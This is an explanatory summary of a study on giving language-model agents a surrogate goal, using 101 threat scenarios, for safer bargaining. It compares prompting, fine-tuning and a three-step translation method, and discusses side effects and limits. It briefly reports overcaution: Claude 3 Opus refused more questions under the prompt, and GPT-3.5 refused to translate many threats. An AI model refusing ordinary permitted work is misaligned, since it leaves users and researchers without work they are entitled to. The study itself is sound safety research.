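In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Caspar Oesterheld and four colleagues tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios with help from GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner called David to buy a listing in its business directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spend a certain sum on spreading damaging rumours if he refuses. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same sum of its own money. The model, deciding for David, should give in to both threats equally often. Each scenario also had a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas, which the model should ignore.

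They compared four methods:

- **A prompt** that explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning**, which is further training on examples, so that the model responds to threats of burning money as it already responds to ordinary ones.
- **Three separate steps.** The model first decides whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model translates it into the corresponding ordinary threat. A fresh copy of the conversation, with no mention of surrogate goals, then gives the answer.
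- **The same three steps with fine-tuning for the translation.**

The steps are separate because a model that identified a threat as a surrogate might infer that nobody would suffer and refuse the demand. A human official asked to pay to save an empty dam would be tempted to do the same.

Fine-tuning came closest to making the models respond equally to both kinds of threat. The three-step method was close behind, and the simple prompt did far worse. To check for side effects, the researchers wrote 1,216 more scenarios in which money might burn without any threat, such as a bush fire approaching a house full of cash, and measured how much each method changed the models' choices. The three-step method changed them by roughly 1% to 5% and fine-tuning by about 9%. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5% when the model reasoned in writing first and by more than 10% when it did not.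 It also lowered the scores of one model, Claude 3 Opus, on general tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions. The researchers favour the three-step method overall because it did nearly as well as fine-tuning on the main test and had the fewest side effects.

These models are old. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions date from November 2023, and Claude 3 Opus from early 2024. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the three-step method produced answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones until the researchers told them not to, and some seemed inclined never to give in to any threat, so the researchers wrote a more elaborate prompt to get varied behaviour. Current models follow complicated instructions much better, and the ranking of the methods may not hold for them.

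The experiment measured whether a model treats two written threats alike, but it didn't include another agent who had to decide which threat to make or whether to believe that the model cared about burning money. The researchers suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real target could also, for example, run advertisements to counter the rumours. It isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

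The three-step method works only if the model recognises surrogate threats. If it misses one, it treats the burning of money as harmless and refuses, and a threatener who notices will go back to spreading rumours. If it wrongly identifies one, an agent that gives catastrophe extra weight might pay a great deal to stop an artist from burning a banknote. The threats in the 101 scenarios were fairly easy to recognise because the threatener always stated the condition. But a shopkeeper who says he will burn his unsold stock tomorrow unless someone buys it at full price may be making a surrogate threat or describing what he does every week. Telling these apart requires knowing whether he would have burned the stock if nobody had been listening.
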